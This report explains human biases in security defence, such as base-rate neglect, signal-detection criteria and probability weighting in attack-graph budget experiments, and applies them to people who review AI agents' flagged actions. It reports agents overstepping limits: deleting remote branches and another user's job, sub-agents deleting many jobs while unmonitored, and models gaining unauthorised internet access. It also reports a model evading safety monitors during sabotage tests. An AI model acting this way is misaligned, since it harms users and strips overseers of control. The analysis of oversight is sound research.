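# Human biases in security defence and the human review of AI agents' actions

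## How does a warning reach a human reviewer, and what counts as a bias?

Human biases in security defence are systematic errors that people make when they protect computer systems. Defenders are the people who decide where security effort goes or who respond to signs of attack. They have to judge how likely an attack is, which weaknesses to fix first and whether a warning is real. They rarely have full information and often have little time. Psychologists and economists have documented systematic errors in such judgements, and security researchers have looked for the same errors among defenders.

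The subject now also matters for AI safety. Companies let AI agents, programs built around a language model that carry out tasks in many steps, run commands and change files on real systems. Agents sometimes do harmful things, so companies use automated monitors to check their actions and pass some of those actions to a person for a decision. That person's job is similar enough to a security analyst's that the older evidence on analysts is useful, though the two jobs differ in important ways.

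### The analyst and the reviewer

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems and investigates alerts, the warnings that conventional security tools raise. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. Detection tools turn raw logs into alerts, which a central platform collects. Junior analysts sort the alerts, more senior analysts investigate those that look serious, and a third group hunts for threats and does forensic work. A large company may log tens of billions of events a day or more, from which its detection rules produce hundreds or thousands of alerts per shift. A typical alert might report a login from an unfamiliar country. The analyst checks whether the employee is travelling and what the account did next, then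 closes the alert or passes it to a more senior analyst.

The reviewer of an AI agent judges flags, which are actions that a monitor or a rule has marked for a human decision. Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, by default asks its user for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. Some dangerous cases look ordinary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may only have meant the copies on their own machine. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

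An analyst mostly looks for an intruder. In these two cases there is no intruder, and the reviewer has to work out what the user authorised. The reviewer is also often the user, who wants the task finished. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list this double role among the obstacles to good oversight. They also list approval fatigue, in which people who are repeatedly asked for permission stop paying attention to what they approve.

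### From action to decision

In both settings the chain has the same links. Something happens, or an agent proposes to do something. A monitor gives the action a score for how likely it is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises a flag. The flag joins a queue, and a person may or may not get to it. If someone does, that person decides whether the action is harmful. The chance of catching a harmful action is therefore a product:

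chance of catching it = chance of a flag × chance of a review × chance of a correct judgement

Each chance applies only to the harmful actions that reach that link in the chain. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions, staff review half of the flags, and reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful actions they look at. The chain then catches 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 36%, of harmful actions. A perfect monitor would raise that only to 40%, while reviewing every flag would double it to 72%. A company that publishes only its monitor's performance gives outsiders just one of the three numbers they need to calculate the overall rate.

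### How AI companies run the chain in late 2026

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) distinguishes monitoring after an action from controls that block the action before it takes effect. A person who reads the record afterwards can limit the damage but may be too late to prevent it.

Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring covers its internal traffic unevenly. According to a security blog's summary of the company's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one monitor checks 25% of the common coding agents' actions that have real consequences. For most other internal traffic in which a model uses tools, the sampling rate is 0.2%. Another automated stage filters out false alarms, and researchers manually review about 50 records of agents' work a week. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, a single harmful action has at most a 1 in 500 chance of being flagged, however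 good the monitor is. Some traffic had no coverage. The blog describes a case in which sub-agents ran unmonitored on a sensitive computing cluster, and staff found out when one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

Outsiders know least about what happens between a monitor's flag and a human's review. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attack records but not how many of those records reach a person, since later filters can discard them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported that its monitor flagged every record that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

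Blocking controls act sooner, often without involving a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) replaces most of the approval prompts. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. The software stops and prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. No one is therefore asked to review a single blocked action, or a harmful action that the classifier allows. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a stricter rule for the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations, in which a classifier that detects an attempt to escape the test environment blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

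OpenAI widened its monitoring over the summer. It began monitoring whole sequences of actions after a long-running model misbehaved in internal use, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a later system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious activity to slower automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers.

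In September OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to all use of its GPT-6 Astra model outside the company that involves tools. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instruct it to carry out sabotage. A monitor may work less well against a model that is trying to evade it than its record on ordinary mistakes suggests.

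### Why most flags are false

A monitor's hit rate is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. People often confuse the hit rate with precision, but the two can differ greatly.

In a hypothetical example, a monitor with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate checks 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful (a base rate of 0.1%).

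| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| No flag | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the monitor's 1,089 flags are real, a precision of 8.3%, even though the monitor sounds excellent. The reviewer therefore sees about eleven harmless actions for every harmful one. Raising the hit rate to 100% would increase precision to only 9.1%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would increase it to 47%. Precision depends mostly on the false alarm rate because the pool contains so many harmless actions.

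The argument comes from Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The fallacy is people's common habit of ignoring the base rate when judging what a positive result means. Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so two records in every 100,000 are suspicious. If a detector caught all of them and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be real. With a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and at that point, he wrote, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

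The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the prediction about people was weaker when Axelsson made it, because nobody had yet run experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms. He relied instead on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. Later work on SOCs calls the problem alert fatigue.

Real queues can be much worse than the example. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC where about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a true attack. AI companies face the same imbalance when they search their own records. After models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first pass picked out 9.2 million, more than any human team could have read. Anthropic had Claude review those, and it re-identified four incidents that were already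 known.

The usual remedy is to add a second automated stage, as Anthropic does in auto mode. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, wrongly stops 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of harmful ones. A slower stage then reasons through whatever the filter stopped. Together they wrongly stop 0.4% of harmless actions and miss 17% of harmful ones, more than twice the filter's own miss rate. At the base rate in the example, the filter alone would have a precision of about 1% and the full pipeline about 17%. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, so the pipeline's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

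### Telling cases apart, and being ready to say "harmful"

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s from work on radar, offers a way to test whether Anthropic's second stage got better at recognising harm or only became more reluctant to call actions harmful. In this theory, the judge, whether a monitor or a person, forms an impression of how suspicious each action looks. Harmful actions look more suspicious on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the groups, and it measures how well the judge can tell them apart. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the judge starts to say "harmful". A judge who blocks everything has a perfect hit rate but no sensitivity, because they treat harmful and harmless actions the same way.

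If impressions in each group follow bell curves of equal width, sensitivity is easy to compute:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For the monitor in the worked example, d′ is 1.28 + 2.33, or about 3.6. Anthropic's full pipeline, with an 83% hit rate and a 0.4% false alarm rate, also scores about 3.6. By this measure the two are equally good at telling cases apart, but the pipeline has a stricter criterion. The fast filter alone scores about 2.9, so the second stage seems both to have made the pipeline better at telling cases apart and to have raised the amount of evidence needed to block an action. These figures are rough because Anthropic measured hits and false alarms on separate sets of actions.

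Moving the criterion only trades misses against false alarms. Raising sensitivity takes better information, more skill or more time on each case.

### What counts as a bias

Signal detection theorists often call a person's tendency to favour one answer a "response bias", but such a tendency can be sensible. Airport screeners, for example, should search a bag on slight suspicion. In research on decisions, a bias is a systematic departure from the choice that minimises expected loss, which is the sum of the possible losses, each weighted by its probability.

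A reviewer's best choice depends on the probability p that the action is harmful, the loss M from approving a harmful action, and the loss B from blocking a harmless one. Blocking is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × B, which means when p is greater than B / (B + M). If M is 100 times B, the reviewer should block any action with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. A flagged action in the worked example has an 8.3% chance, which is well above that threshold even before the reviewer inspects it. If M is only five times B, the threshold is about 17%, and the reviewer should approve the flagged action unless closer inspection reveals something worse. A high approval rate therefore does not prove bias on its own. Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts, which could mean that they are careless or that most of the requests are harmless.

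"Systematic" means that the errors go in the same direction under the same conditions, so averaging over many people does not remove them. Random errors, such as approving a command on Monday and blocking an identical one on Tuesday, tend to average out. A reviewer who lacks the skill to read the command has low sensitivity, which no change of criterion will fix. A reviewer who lacks time could have judged the action correctly but spent only four seconds on it or never opened it. Bias, random error, lack of skill and lack of time all lower the chance of catching harm, and they can look alike to an observer.

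The losses in this definition are harder to establish at work than in an experiment. In an experiment, the researcher sets them, usually as payments, so there is a correct answer to compare people's decisions with. At work, they may not be written down, and the reviewer's own losses can differ from the employer's. An analyst who is blamed for missing an attack but not for wasting an afternoon on a false alarm may be minimising their own expected loss rather than the company's.

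An episode at Anthropic shows how hard it is to tell bias from other causes of error. Anthropic found that in some cases human reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false positives. The flags concerned training environments, the simulated tasks on which models learn, rather than agents' actions, and dismissing them left flawed environments in use for longer than they should have been. The reviewers may have expected false alarms and set the bar for accepting a flag too high, which would be a bias if the losses did not justify it. They may also have been short of time, since the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, or have failed to recognise the flaws. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the flags more precise. The tighter criteria will help most if the reviewers had set the bar too high, and much less if they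 were overloaded.

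## How does misjudging probabilities distort a defence budget?

A defender who treats the probabilities of attack as larger or smaller than they are can spend badly even with a perfect estimate of the losses. One such error is probability weighting, the tendency to act as if small stated probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. Psychologists and economists have studied it for almost fifty years, and researchers at Purdue University have worked out how it would affect a security budget.

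### The weighting curve

*Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) models how people choose between gambles. In the classical theory, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. Kahneman and Tversky replaced the probability with a "decision weight", which is higher than the probability when the probability is low and generally lower otherwise. They suggested that this could help explain the appeal of both insurance and lottery tickets. Researchers infer the weights from people's choices, so they don't measure what people believe. Someone can know that a risk is 5% and still act as if it were 15%.

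Later researchers looked for an equation that fits the pattern. The Purdue group uses one from Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a)

Here p is the true probability, w(p) is the weight a person gives it, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that differs from person to person. When a is 1, the weight equals the probability. The smaller a is, the stronger the distortion. For example, suppose the true probability is 5% and a is 0.6. The negative logarithm of 0.05 is about 3.00, raising that to the power 0.6 gives 1.93, and exp(−1.93) is about 0.14, so a 5% chance feels like 14%. The same steps turn a true 73% into about 61%.

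| True probability | Weight when a = 0.6 | Weight when a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 12% |
| 5% | 14% | 18% |
| 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 73% | 61% | 57% |
| 99% | 94% | 90% |

The curve crosses the true probability at 1/e, or about 37%, whatever the value of a. This is close to the crossing point of about one third in the empirical estimates Prelec wanted to match.

The steepness of the curve matters more to a defender than its height. *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights* (Tversky and Wakker, 1995) describes a weighting function in which an event has the most impact when it makes an impossible outcome possible or a possible outcome certain. With an a of 0.5, raising a component's protection from nothing to 5% feels like a gain of 18 percentage points, while raising it from 40% to 45% feels like a gain of about 2.5. A defender who weights probabilities this way will be too keen to add a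 little protection to every component that has none.

### Dividing 24 units

An attack graph is a diagram of the steps an attacker can take to reach a valuable target. Its points are systems or components, and its edges are the steps from one to the next. Spending money to defend an edge raises the chance of stopping an attacker there.

Woods, Abdallah and colleagues (2021), in *Network defense and behavioral biases*, use a graph with five edges and two paths to the target. The paths share one edge, and each has two edges of its own. The defender has 24 units to spend on the edges. An edge with x units on it stops an attack with probability 1 − exp(−x/18.2), independently of the other edges. The researchers chose 18.2 so that one unit would give about 5% protection, a probability that people commonly overweight, and 24 units would give 73%, which people commonly underweight.

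An attacker gets past an edge with probability exp(−x/18.2), where x is the number of units spent on that edge. Each path has three edges, and multiplying their probabilities gives exp(−T/18.2), where T is the total spent along the path. The division of that total among the three edges makes no difference. A unit on the shared edge adds one to the totals of both paths. Doing the same without the shared edge takes two units, one for each path, because the attacker can choose either. The best plan for an unbiased defender is therefore to put all 24 units on the shared edge, which stops the attacker 73% of the time.

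*Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version for a single target. The defender should find the smallest set of edges whose removal would cut every path, then divide the budget B equally among those edges. If that set has N edges, the graph also contains N paths with no edge in common. Under any plan, at least one of those paths must receive B/N or less, so no plan can guarantee more than B/N on every path, and the equal division guarantees that amount. The proof assumes that protection follows the exponential form and that all paths are equally easy to attack before any spending.

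A first unit on an unprotected edge stops 5% of attacks, but to a defender with an a of 0.5 it seems to stop 18%, so moving a unit there from the shared edge seems well worth it. Woods and colleagues calculate that this defender will put 17.36 units on the shared edge and 1.66 on each of the other four. The total along each path falls to 20.68 units, and true protection falls to 68%. An even split, which some people choose in experiments, gives each path only 14.4 units and protects the target 55% of the time.

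Applying the formula to all three plans shows why the defender would not notice the mistake.

| Plan | Shared edge | Each other edge | True protection | Protection as it feels when a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the shared edge | 24 | 0 | 73% | 57% |
| The biased defender's choice | 17.36 | 1.66 | 68% | 69% |
| Even split | 4.8 | 4.8 | 55% | 65% |

The best of the three plans looks like the worst to this defender. Their estimate for the plan they choose is almost exactly right, so checking it against the record of attacks would not reveal the problem either.

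### When the error is expensive

A different graph can make this modest loss of five percentage points much larger or remove it. Woods and colleagues describe a graph with two separate paths, one of five edges and one of two. An unbiased defender gives each path 12 units, for 48% protection. A defender with an a of 0.5 puts less than one unit on each edge of the long path, 4.82 in total, and 19.18 on the short path. By the formula, this defender sees both paths as 63% secure, greatly overestimating the combined protection of the long path's five thin layers. The short path is actually 65% secure and the long one 23%, so an attacker who picks the long path faces about half the protection that an even division would have given.

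The bias barely reduces protection in the opposite case, where protection rises steeply with the first unit and then flattens. Suppose one unit on an edge stops 18% of attacks and 24 units stop 65%. On the graph with the shared edge, even an unbiased defender should now put 15.64 units on the shared edge and 2.09 on each of the others. The defender with an a of 0.5 spreads the budget a little more, and both end up with about 74% protection. A spread-out budget therefore does not prove bias. An observer would need to know how much protection each unit buys, and Woods and colleagues concede that in practice this is far from clear to outsiders.

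The amount of protection lost to bias also depends on the attacker. In these models the attacker sees how the defender has spent the budget, judges the probabilities correctly and takes the weakest path. Woods and colleagues defend this assumption as planning for the worst case. A defender faces many possible attackers and cannot guess the abilities of each, but a plan that protects against the best-informed attacker protects at least as well against the rest. The assumption makes no difference to the protection figures in the table above, because both paths are equally strong under each plan. It makes a large difference on the graph with the long and short paths, where the biased plan would still give 44% protection against an attacker who picked a path by tossing a coin, only four points below the unbiased plan.

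An AI agent that misreads a request and deletes the wrong branches is not looking for a gap in the controls, so an unevenly protected system may still catch the mistake. But a model that is trying to evade its monitors, and has some information about where they are, is closer to the attacker in the theory.

The argument depends mostly on a further assumption, that the defender in the model distorts the probability for each edge separately and only then combines them. If the defender instead worked out the true chance of stopping an attack along a whole path and distorted that single number, the bias would have no effect on the budget. A higher probability always gets a higher weight, so the plans would stay in the correct order and the defender would still pick the best one, while misjudging how good it is.

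It is uncertain which description fits real people. Aydogan, Bleichrodt and Gao (2016), in *An experimental test of reduction invariance*, found support for the condition underlying Prelec's formula, but only mixed evidence that people treat a gamble with several stages like the equivalent single-stage gamble. Security managers may be especially likely to judge edge by edge, because the threat assessment tools that Woods and colleagues mention report how likely an attacker is to breach each component. In theory, a tool that reported the chance of a breach along each complete path would remove the distortion.

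### Several defenders in one system

Large systems usually have several defenders, each with their own budget and assets to protect. An attacker may reach one defender's assets by going through another's. Abdallah and colleagues proved that the game between these defenders always has at least one equilibrium, a set of budgets in which no defender thinks they could do better by changing only their own. Some games have several equilibria, and the true losses differ between them.

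To measure the damage, they compare the total expected loss in the worst equilibrium with the loss if one unbiased planner controlled all the money. This ratio, which they call the "price of behavioral anarchy", can be as high as exp(B), where B is the combined budget, and they construct a chain of assets that comes arbitrarily close to that limit. The chain is little help in judging the effect of bias, however, because its defenders do just as badly when they are unbiased. Each guards their own asset and neglects the first link, though defending that link would have protected everybody. A case study of an electricity system with two defenders shows the effect of bias more clearly. There the ratio fell to 1 as the defenders' bias disappeared, and for biased defenders it grew with the budget, because they spread more of the extra money over edges that mattered less.

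Bias can also help the group. In another of their examples, the first defender has 5 units and the second has 20, and the first defender's asset lies on the way to the second's. Each loses 200 if their asset falls. An unbiased second defender puts all 20 units on the last edge, which protects only their own asset. A biased second defender, with an a of 0.6, moves about 5 of those units to earlier edges, which also protects the first defender's asset. The combined expected loss falls from 16.42 to 1.13. The second defender's own expected loss barely rises, because they had far more protection than they needed.

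Hota and Sundaram, in *Interdependent Security Games under Behavioral Probability Weighting*, found similarly mixed effects in a simpler setting, where the chance of an attack on everyone depends on the group's average spending. Identical, unbiased players all protect themselves fully until the group exceeds a certain size. Beyond that, each player's contribution makes too little difference to justify its cost, so they all stop spending and a successful attack becomes certain. If the players misjudge probabilities, the chance of an attack can instead rise gradually as the group grows. A fully protected group may even stay fully protected, because each player overestimates the small risk that cutting back would add. Stronger bias raises spending when an attack is nearly certain but lowers it when the risk is only moderately high.

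These results are mathematical and do not establish whether actual defenders have an a below 1. They show, however, that removing one team's bias does not always make the whole system safer.

### Risks people read about and risks they meet

All these models assume that someone tells the defender the probabilities. Many people who deal with security are never told them and learn how common attacks are from the cases they handle. Experiments suggest that learning from experience in this way can reverse the error.

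*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment in which 100 students chose between pairs of gambles for small amounts of real money. Half the students read a description of each gamble. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press them as often as they liked, seeing one outcome per press, before making their real choice. In one problem, which resembles a security decision, the students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Accepting the certain loss, which is like paying for a safeguard, was slightly better on average. Of the students who read the description, 64% accepted it, compared with only 28% of those who learned from the buttons.

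In all six problems, the rare outcome had less influence on the students who used the buttons, although the difference in one problem was not statistically significant. The two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Part of the reason was that students pressed the buttons only about 15 times per problem. In small samples, most people see a rare event less often than its probability would suggest, and 78% of these students did. They also gave more weight to their later draws. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

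Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, objected that this was hardly a psychological effect. A student who presses a button seven times and sees only zeros does not know that the large loss exists, so they have not underweighted it. When Fox and Hadar reanalysed the original data using the frequencies that each student had seen, most choices fitted prospect theory. In their own replication, students' estimates of the probabilities closely matched what they had seen.

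The objection turned out to be mostly right. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, and in about a third of the trials people never saw one of the possible outcomes. Some gap remained even when people had seen nearly the true frequencies. The gap averaged 10 to 13 percentage points, depending on the measure, well below the 2004 figure. It was about 20 points when one option was safe and the other risky, and much smaller when both were risky.

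More recent work separates what people have seen from how much weight they give it. Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur, in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, report that in earlier analyses people overweighted the rare events they had seen, even more than rare events they had read about. The apparent neglect of rare events therefore comes largely from people who have encountered them too seldom or not at all, while someone who has just encountered one may overreact.

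A planner who divides a budget using written risk estimates is like the students who read descriptions, so the weighting curve is a reasonable first guess at the planner's errors. The fit is imperfect because a planner whose company has gone ten years without a serious breach has also learned from experience, and may have learned the wrong lesson.

A reviewer working through flags is more like the students with the buttons. The reviewer's choice also has the form that produced the larger gap in the pooled data, since blocking an action usually causes a small, fairly predictable loss, while approving it carries a small chance of a large one. How far experience misleads reviewers depends on the precision of the flags. If 8.3% are real, as in the previous section's worked example, about 99% of reviewers will have seen a harmful action within their first 50 flags. But 42% of the time, their last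 ten flags will all have been harmless, which matters if reviewers give recent cases more weight. If only one alert in 10,000 is real, as at the large SOC described there, about 90% of analysts will have handled 1,000 alerts without seeing an attack.

A reviewer who approves a harmful action may never learn that it was harmful, whereas the students saw the true outcome each time they pressed a button. Reviewers who never find out will remember the action as harmless, so harm will seem rarer to them than it is. This adds to the tendency to miss rare targets even while looking for them.

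One organisation can make both errors. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of parents who read that a vaccine causes seizures in about one child in 14,000, and doctors who know the same figure but have almost never seen it happen. Similarly, a planner who has read about a rare attack may pay for an extra monitor. Its flags then go to reviewers who have never seen that attack and have come to expect every flag to be false.

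## How do people divide a defence budget in experiments?

The models in the previous section predict that people who distort probabilities will spread a defence budget too thinly. The Purdue researchers tested this by paying students to defend small networks. Most students did spread their budgets too thinly, but probability weighting seems to explain only part of the error, perhaps a small part.

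### Five networks

Woods and colleagues recruited 91 Purdue students and analysed the results of 87, because the software failed to record decision times for the other four. Each student defended five networks, for ten rounds each. In each round, they divided 24 units among the network's edges, and a computerised attacker that could see the allocation took the weakest path. The students then learned whether they had stopped the attack. One round per network was chosen at random for payment, and a successful defence in that round earned about $4.30. Including pay from the other tasks, students earned an average of about $20 for 45 minutes.

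The students' instructions included a table showing how much protection each number of units would give, so they did not need to know any formula. They could also ask for a calculator, and they earned a small bonus for reading the table correctly.

Three of the networks use the previous section's graph, with a shared edge just before the target. In the standard version, one unit stops 5% of attacks and 24 units stop 73%, as in that section. In the weak-protection version, one unit stops 3% and 24 units stop 54%. In the steep-start version, described earlier, the first unit stops 18%.

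The cross-link network has two paths of two edges each, plus a link that lets an attacker start on one path and finish on the other. Money spent on the link is wasted. If the defender puts six units on each of the other edges, an attacker has to get past 12 units on any route, including the one that crosses over. Every unit moved to the link weakens at least one of the main paths by at least half a unit. Probability weighting should not affect this choice. The last network is the earlier graph with a long path of five edges and a short path of two.

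| Network | Amount of interest | Best plan | Prediction when a = 0.5 | Students' averages over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Units on the shared edge | 24 | 17.4 | 26% put all 24 there |
| Weak protection | Units on the shared edge | 24 | 14.9 | 16% put all 24 there |
| Steep start | Units on the shared edge | 15.6 | 12.7 | 14% put all 24 there |
| Cross-link | Units on the link | 0 | 0 | About a third put nothing there; 46% put more than one unit |
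| Unequal paths | Units on the long path | 12 | 4.8 | 20% put 12 there, 25% put fewer, 55% put more |

In each of the three networks with a shared edge, about 40% of students put less of their budget on that edge than even very strong probability weighting could explain, so something else was affecting their choices.

### Measuring each student's probability weighting

Before the defence tasks, the students played the attacker, which gave the researchers a separate estimate of each student's a, the number in Prelec's formula that shows how strongly a person distorts probabilities. In one example, the attacker can choose a path with two steps that succeed 42% and 41% of the time, or a path that succeeds 6% of the time. The two-step path is better because it works about 17% of the time. But an attacker with an a below about 0.6 inflates the 6% and shrinks the other two probabilities so much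 that the 6% path looks better. The software chose each question based on the student's earlier answers and allowed for occasional mistakes. Students won either a fixed prize or nothing, so a dislike of risk could not affect the estimate.

Most students had only mild probability weighting. A fifth had an a of 0.95 or more, and only a fifth were below 0.64. Many of the theoretical examples use a defender with an a of 0.5, who would therefore be extreme in this group. In theory, a defender with an a of 0.6 on the standard network puts about 19 units on the shared edge and loses about four percentage points of protection. At least four in five students should have lost less than that if probability weighting were their only bias.

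### Spreading, and stopping the attack early or late

To look for other influences on the students' choices, the researchers sorted the students into ten groups with similar plans and examined the most typical student in each. Two of the groups, with about 17% of the students, defended roughly as an unbiased person would. The other eight groups suggested two further biases.

One mistake is naive diversification, which means splitting a budget evenly over the available options whatever their value. The term comes from Benartzi and Thaler's research on retirement savings plans. A saver who does this at least ends up with a mixture of assets, but money spent on any edge of an attack graph protects the same target. Naive diversification can also reduce protection more than probability weighting does. By the experiment's formula, an even split protects the target 41% of the time on the cross-link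 network and 31% on the network with unequal paths, compared with 48% under the best plan for each.

The other bias is a preference for where to stop the attacker. Some students put most of their units near the attacker's starting point, and others put them near the target. Woods and colleagues suggest that stopping an attack early relieves dread, while stopping it late puts off possible bad news. This explanation is speculative, as they partly acknowledge, because the students saw the result all at once instead of watching the attacker advance. Some may instead have pictured security as a wall around the outside.

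This preference does no harm on the cross-link and unequal-path networks, because only the total number of units along each path matters there. On the other three networks it makes the plan much worse, because the shared edge comes last and a student who wants to stop the attacker at the entrance takes units away from that edge. If the shared edge had been at the entrance, the same preference would have improved the plan.

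Both biases predicted how students spent on other networks. In the researchers' regression, each extra unit that a student wasted on the cross-link was associated with an estimated drop of about 3.4 units on the shared edge of the standard network and 2.8 on that of the weak-protection network. Students who defended early on the networks where doing so didn't weaken their defence also put much less on the shared edge where it did.

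Some of the apparent spreading may still be random error. The best amount to put on the cross-link is zero and nobody can put less than that, so every mistake there counts as spreading. Likewise, every mistake on the standard network takes units off the shared edge. A student who divided the units at random in each round would, on average, look like someone who split them evenly. Students who did well on one of the shared-edge networks tended to do well on the others, but that would also happen if some were more careful than others. "Quantal response" models, in which people choose better plans more often but not always, are one way to separate noise from bias. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Human Decision-making in Interdependent Security Games* (Abdallah and Azim, 2025) applies this approach to attack graphs with several defenders.

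### The predictions that failed

If probability weighting causes people to spread their budgets, students with lower values of a should have put less on the shared edge. They did on the standard and weak-protection networks, though the rank correlations were only 0.26 and 0.23. On the steep-start network the correlation was close to zero, which is less surprising because the theory predicts smaller differences there.

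The results changed when Woods and colleagues controlled for the other two biases and for characteristics such as the student's subject and grades. The effect of *a* was then clear on the steep-start network, significant only at the 10% level on the weak-protection network, and not significant on the standard one. None of the three networks had an effect that was significant at the 5% level both with and without the controls.

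On the cross-link network, students with a lower value of *a* wasted more of their budget on the link, although *a* should have made no difference there. The effect disappeared once the regression controlled for their general tendency to spread their budget.

The result for unequal paths contradicted the theory, which predicts that stronger probability weighting makes people neglect the long path. Students with a lower a, meaning stronger weighting, put more on the long path, and the controls did not remove the effect. Naive diversification can explain why over half the students favoured the long path, since an even split gives it 17 of the 24 units, but it does not fully explain why students with a lower a did so more. The two biases have opposite effects on this network, so a student with both could divide the budget correctly by accident.

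Woods and colleagues suspect that their estimate of *a* partly measures cognitive ability, and several results support this. Students with an *a* close to 1 also gave much more consistent answers in the attacker task (a correlation of 0.76), which they had to do without a pen or calculator. A second measure of *a*, based on ordinary lotteries, correlated only weakly with the first (0.17, not statistically significant). Engineering students came closer to the best plan on three of the five networks.

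One prediction did succeed. When the steep start made the other edges more valuable, students with an a of at least 0.9 correctly moved units away from the shared edge, while students with a lower a did not. But greater ability among the students with a higher a could also explain this result.

The evidence that people spread a defence budget too thinly is therefore much stronger than the evidence that probability weighting makes them do it. A single plan also isn't enough to tell whether probability weighting influenced the person who made it. Woods and colleagues give the example of a student who puts 16 units on the shared edge and two on each of the others. The student might have fairly strong probability weighting, milder weighting with some preference for an even split, or no weighting and a mixture of the other two biases.

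### What ten rounds of feedback teach

A related study from the same laboratory, *Morshed* (Abdallah, Woods and colleagues, 2020), found nearly the same proportions. In it, 145 students divided 24 units on two networks, one with a shared edge and one with a cross-link. They received $5 for taking part and another $7.50 for each network they had defended successfully in a randomly chosen round. On the first network, 27% made the best choice, which was to put everything on the shared edge. On the second, 29% put nothing on the cross-link. *BASCPS* (2020) appears to report the same 145 students, so it does not count as a further replication.

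These students also played ten rounds on each network and saw after every round whether the attack had succeeded. Over the ten rounds, the average amount they put on the shared edge rose by about one unit, and their spending on the cross-link fell only slightly. On the standard network in the other experiment, moving one unit to the shared edge in equal parts from the other edges would add only about one percentage point of protection.

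Woods and colleagues found somewhat more learning on some of their networks. Using a regression, they estimated that the amount on the shared edge rose by about 0.2 units per round on the standard network and 0.5 on the weak-protection one, while waste on the cross-link fell by about 0.25 units per round. They found no clear trend on the other two. They think ten rounds were probably too few for students to learn fully, and biases might shrink further with more practice.

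Defenders would need a lot of practice to learn which plan is best if their only feedback were whether an attack succeeded. On the standard network, the best plan stops 73% of attacks and an even split stops 55%. A defender would have to try each plan about 100 times to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. A defender with an a of 0.5 chooses a plan that stops 68%, and it would take more than 1,000 rounds of each to tell that plan from the best one.

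The students also stood to lose little money by dividing the budget poorly. On the standard network, splitting it evenly throughout cost a student 80 cents on average, and following the plan predicted for a = 0.5 cost 23 cents. Larger stakes might have made them think harder, but would not have made the feedback more informative.

### Algorithms that guide defenders

Abdallah and colleagues propose correcting these errors with software called Morshed. For a single decision, Morshed uses the attack graph, the budget and the loss from each possible breach to calculate the plan an unbiased defender would choose. A manager could then compare that plan with their own.

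For repeated decisions, the software can learn in two ways, separately or together. The first counts how often attackers took each path in recent rounds and shifts the budget towards the paths they favour. The second is meant to gradually eliminate the defender's probability weighting. In each round, a simulated defender picks a value for the parameter *a* and spends accordingly. The smaller the resulting loss, the more likely the defender is to pick that value again.

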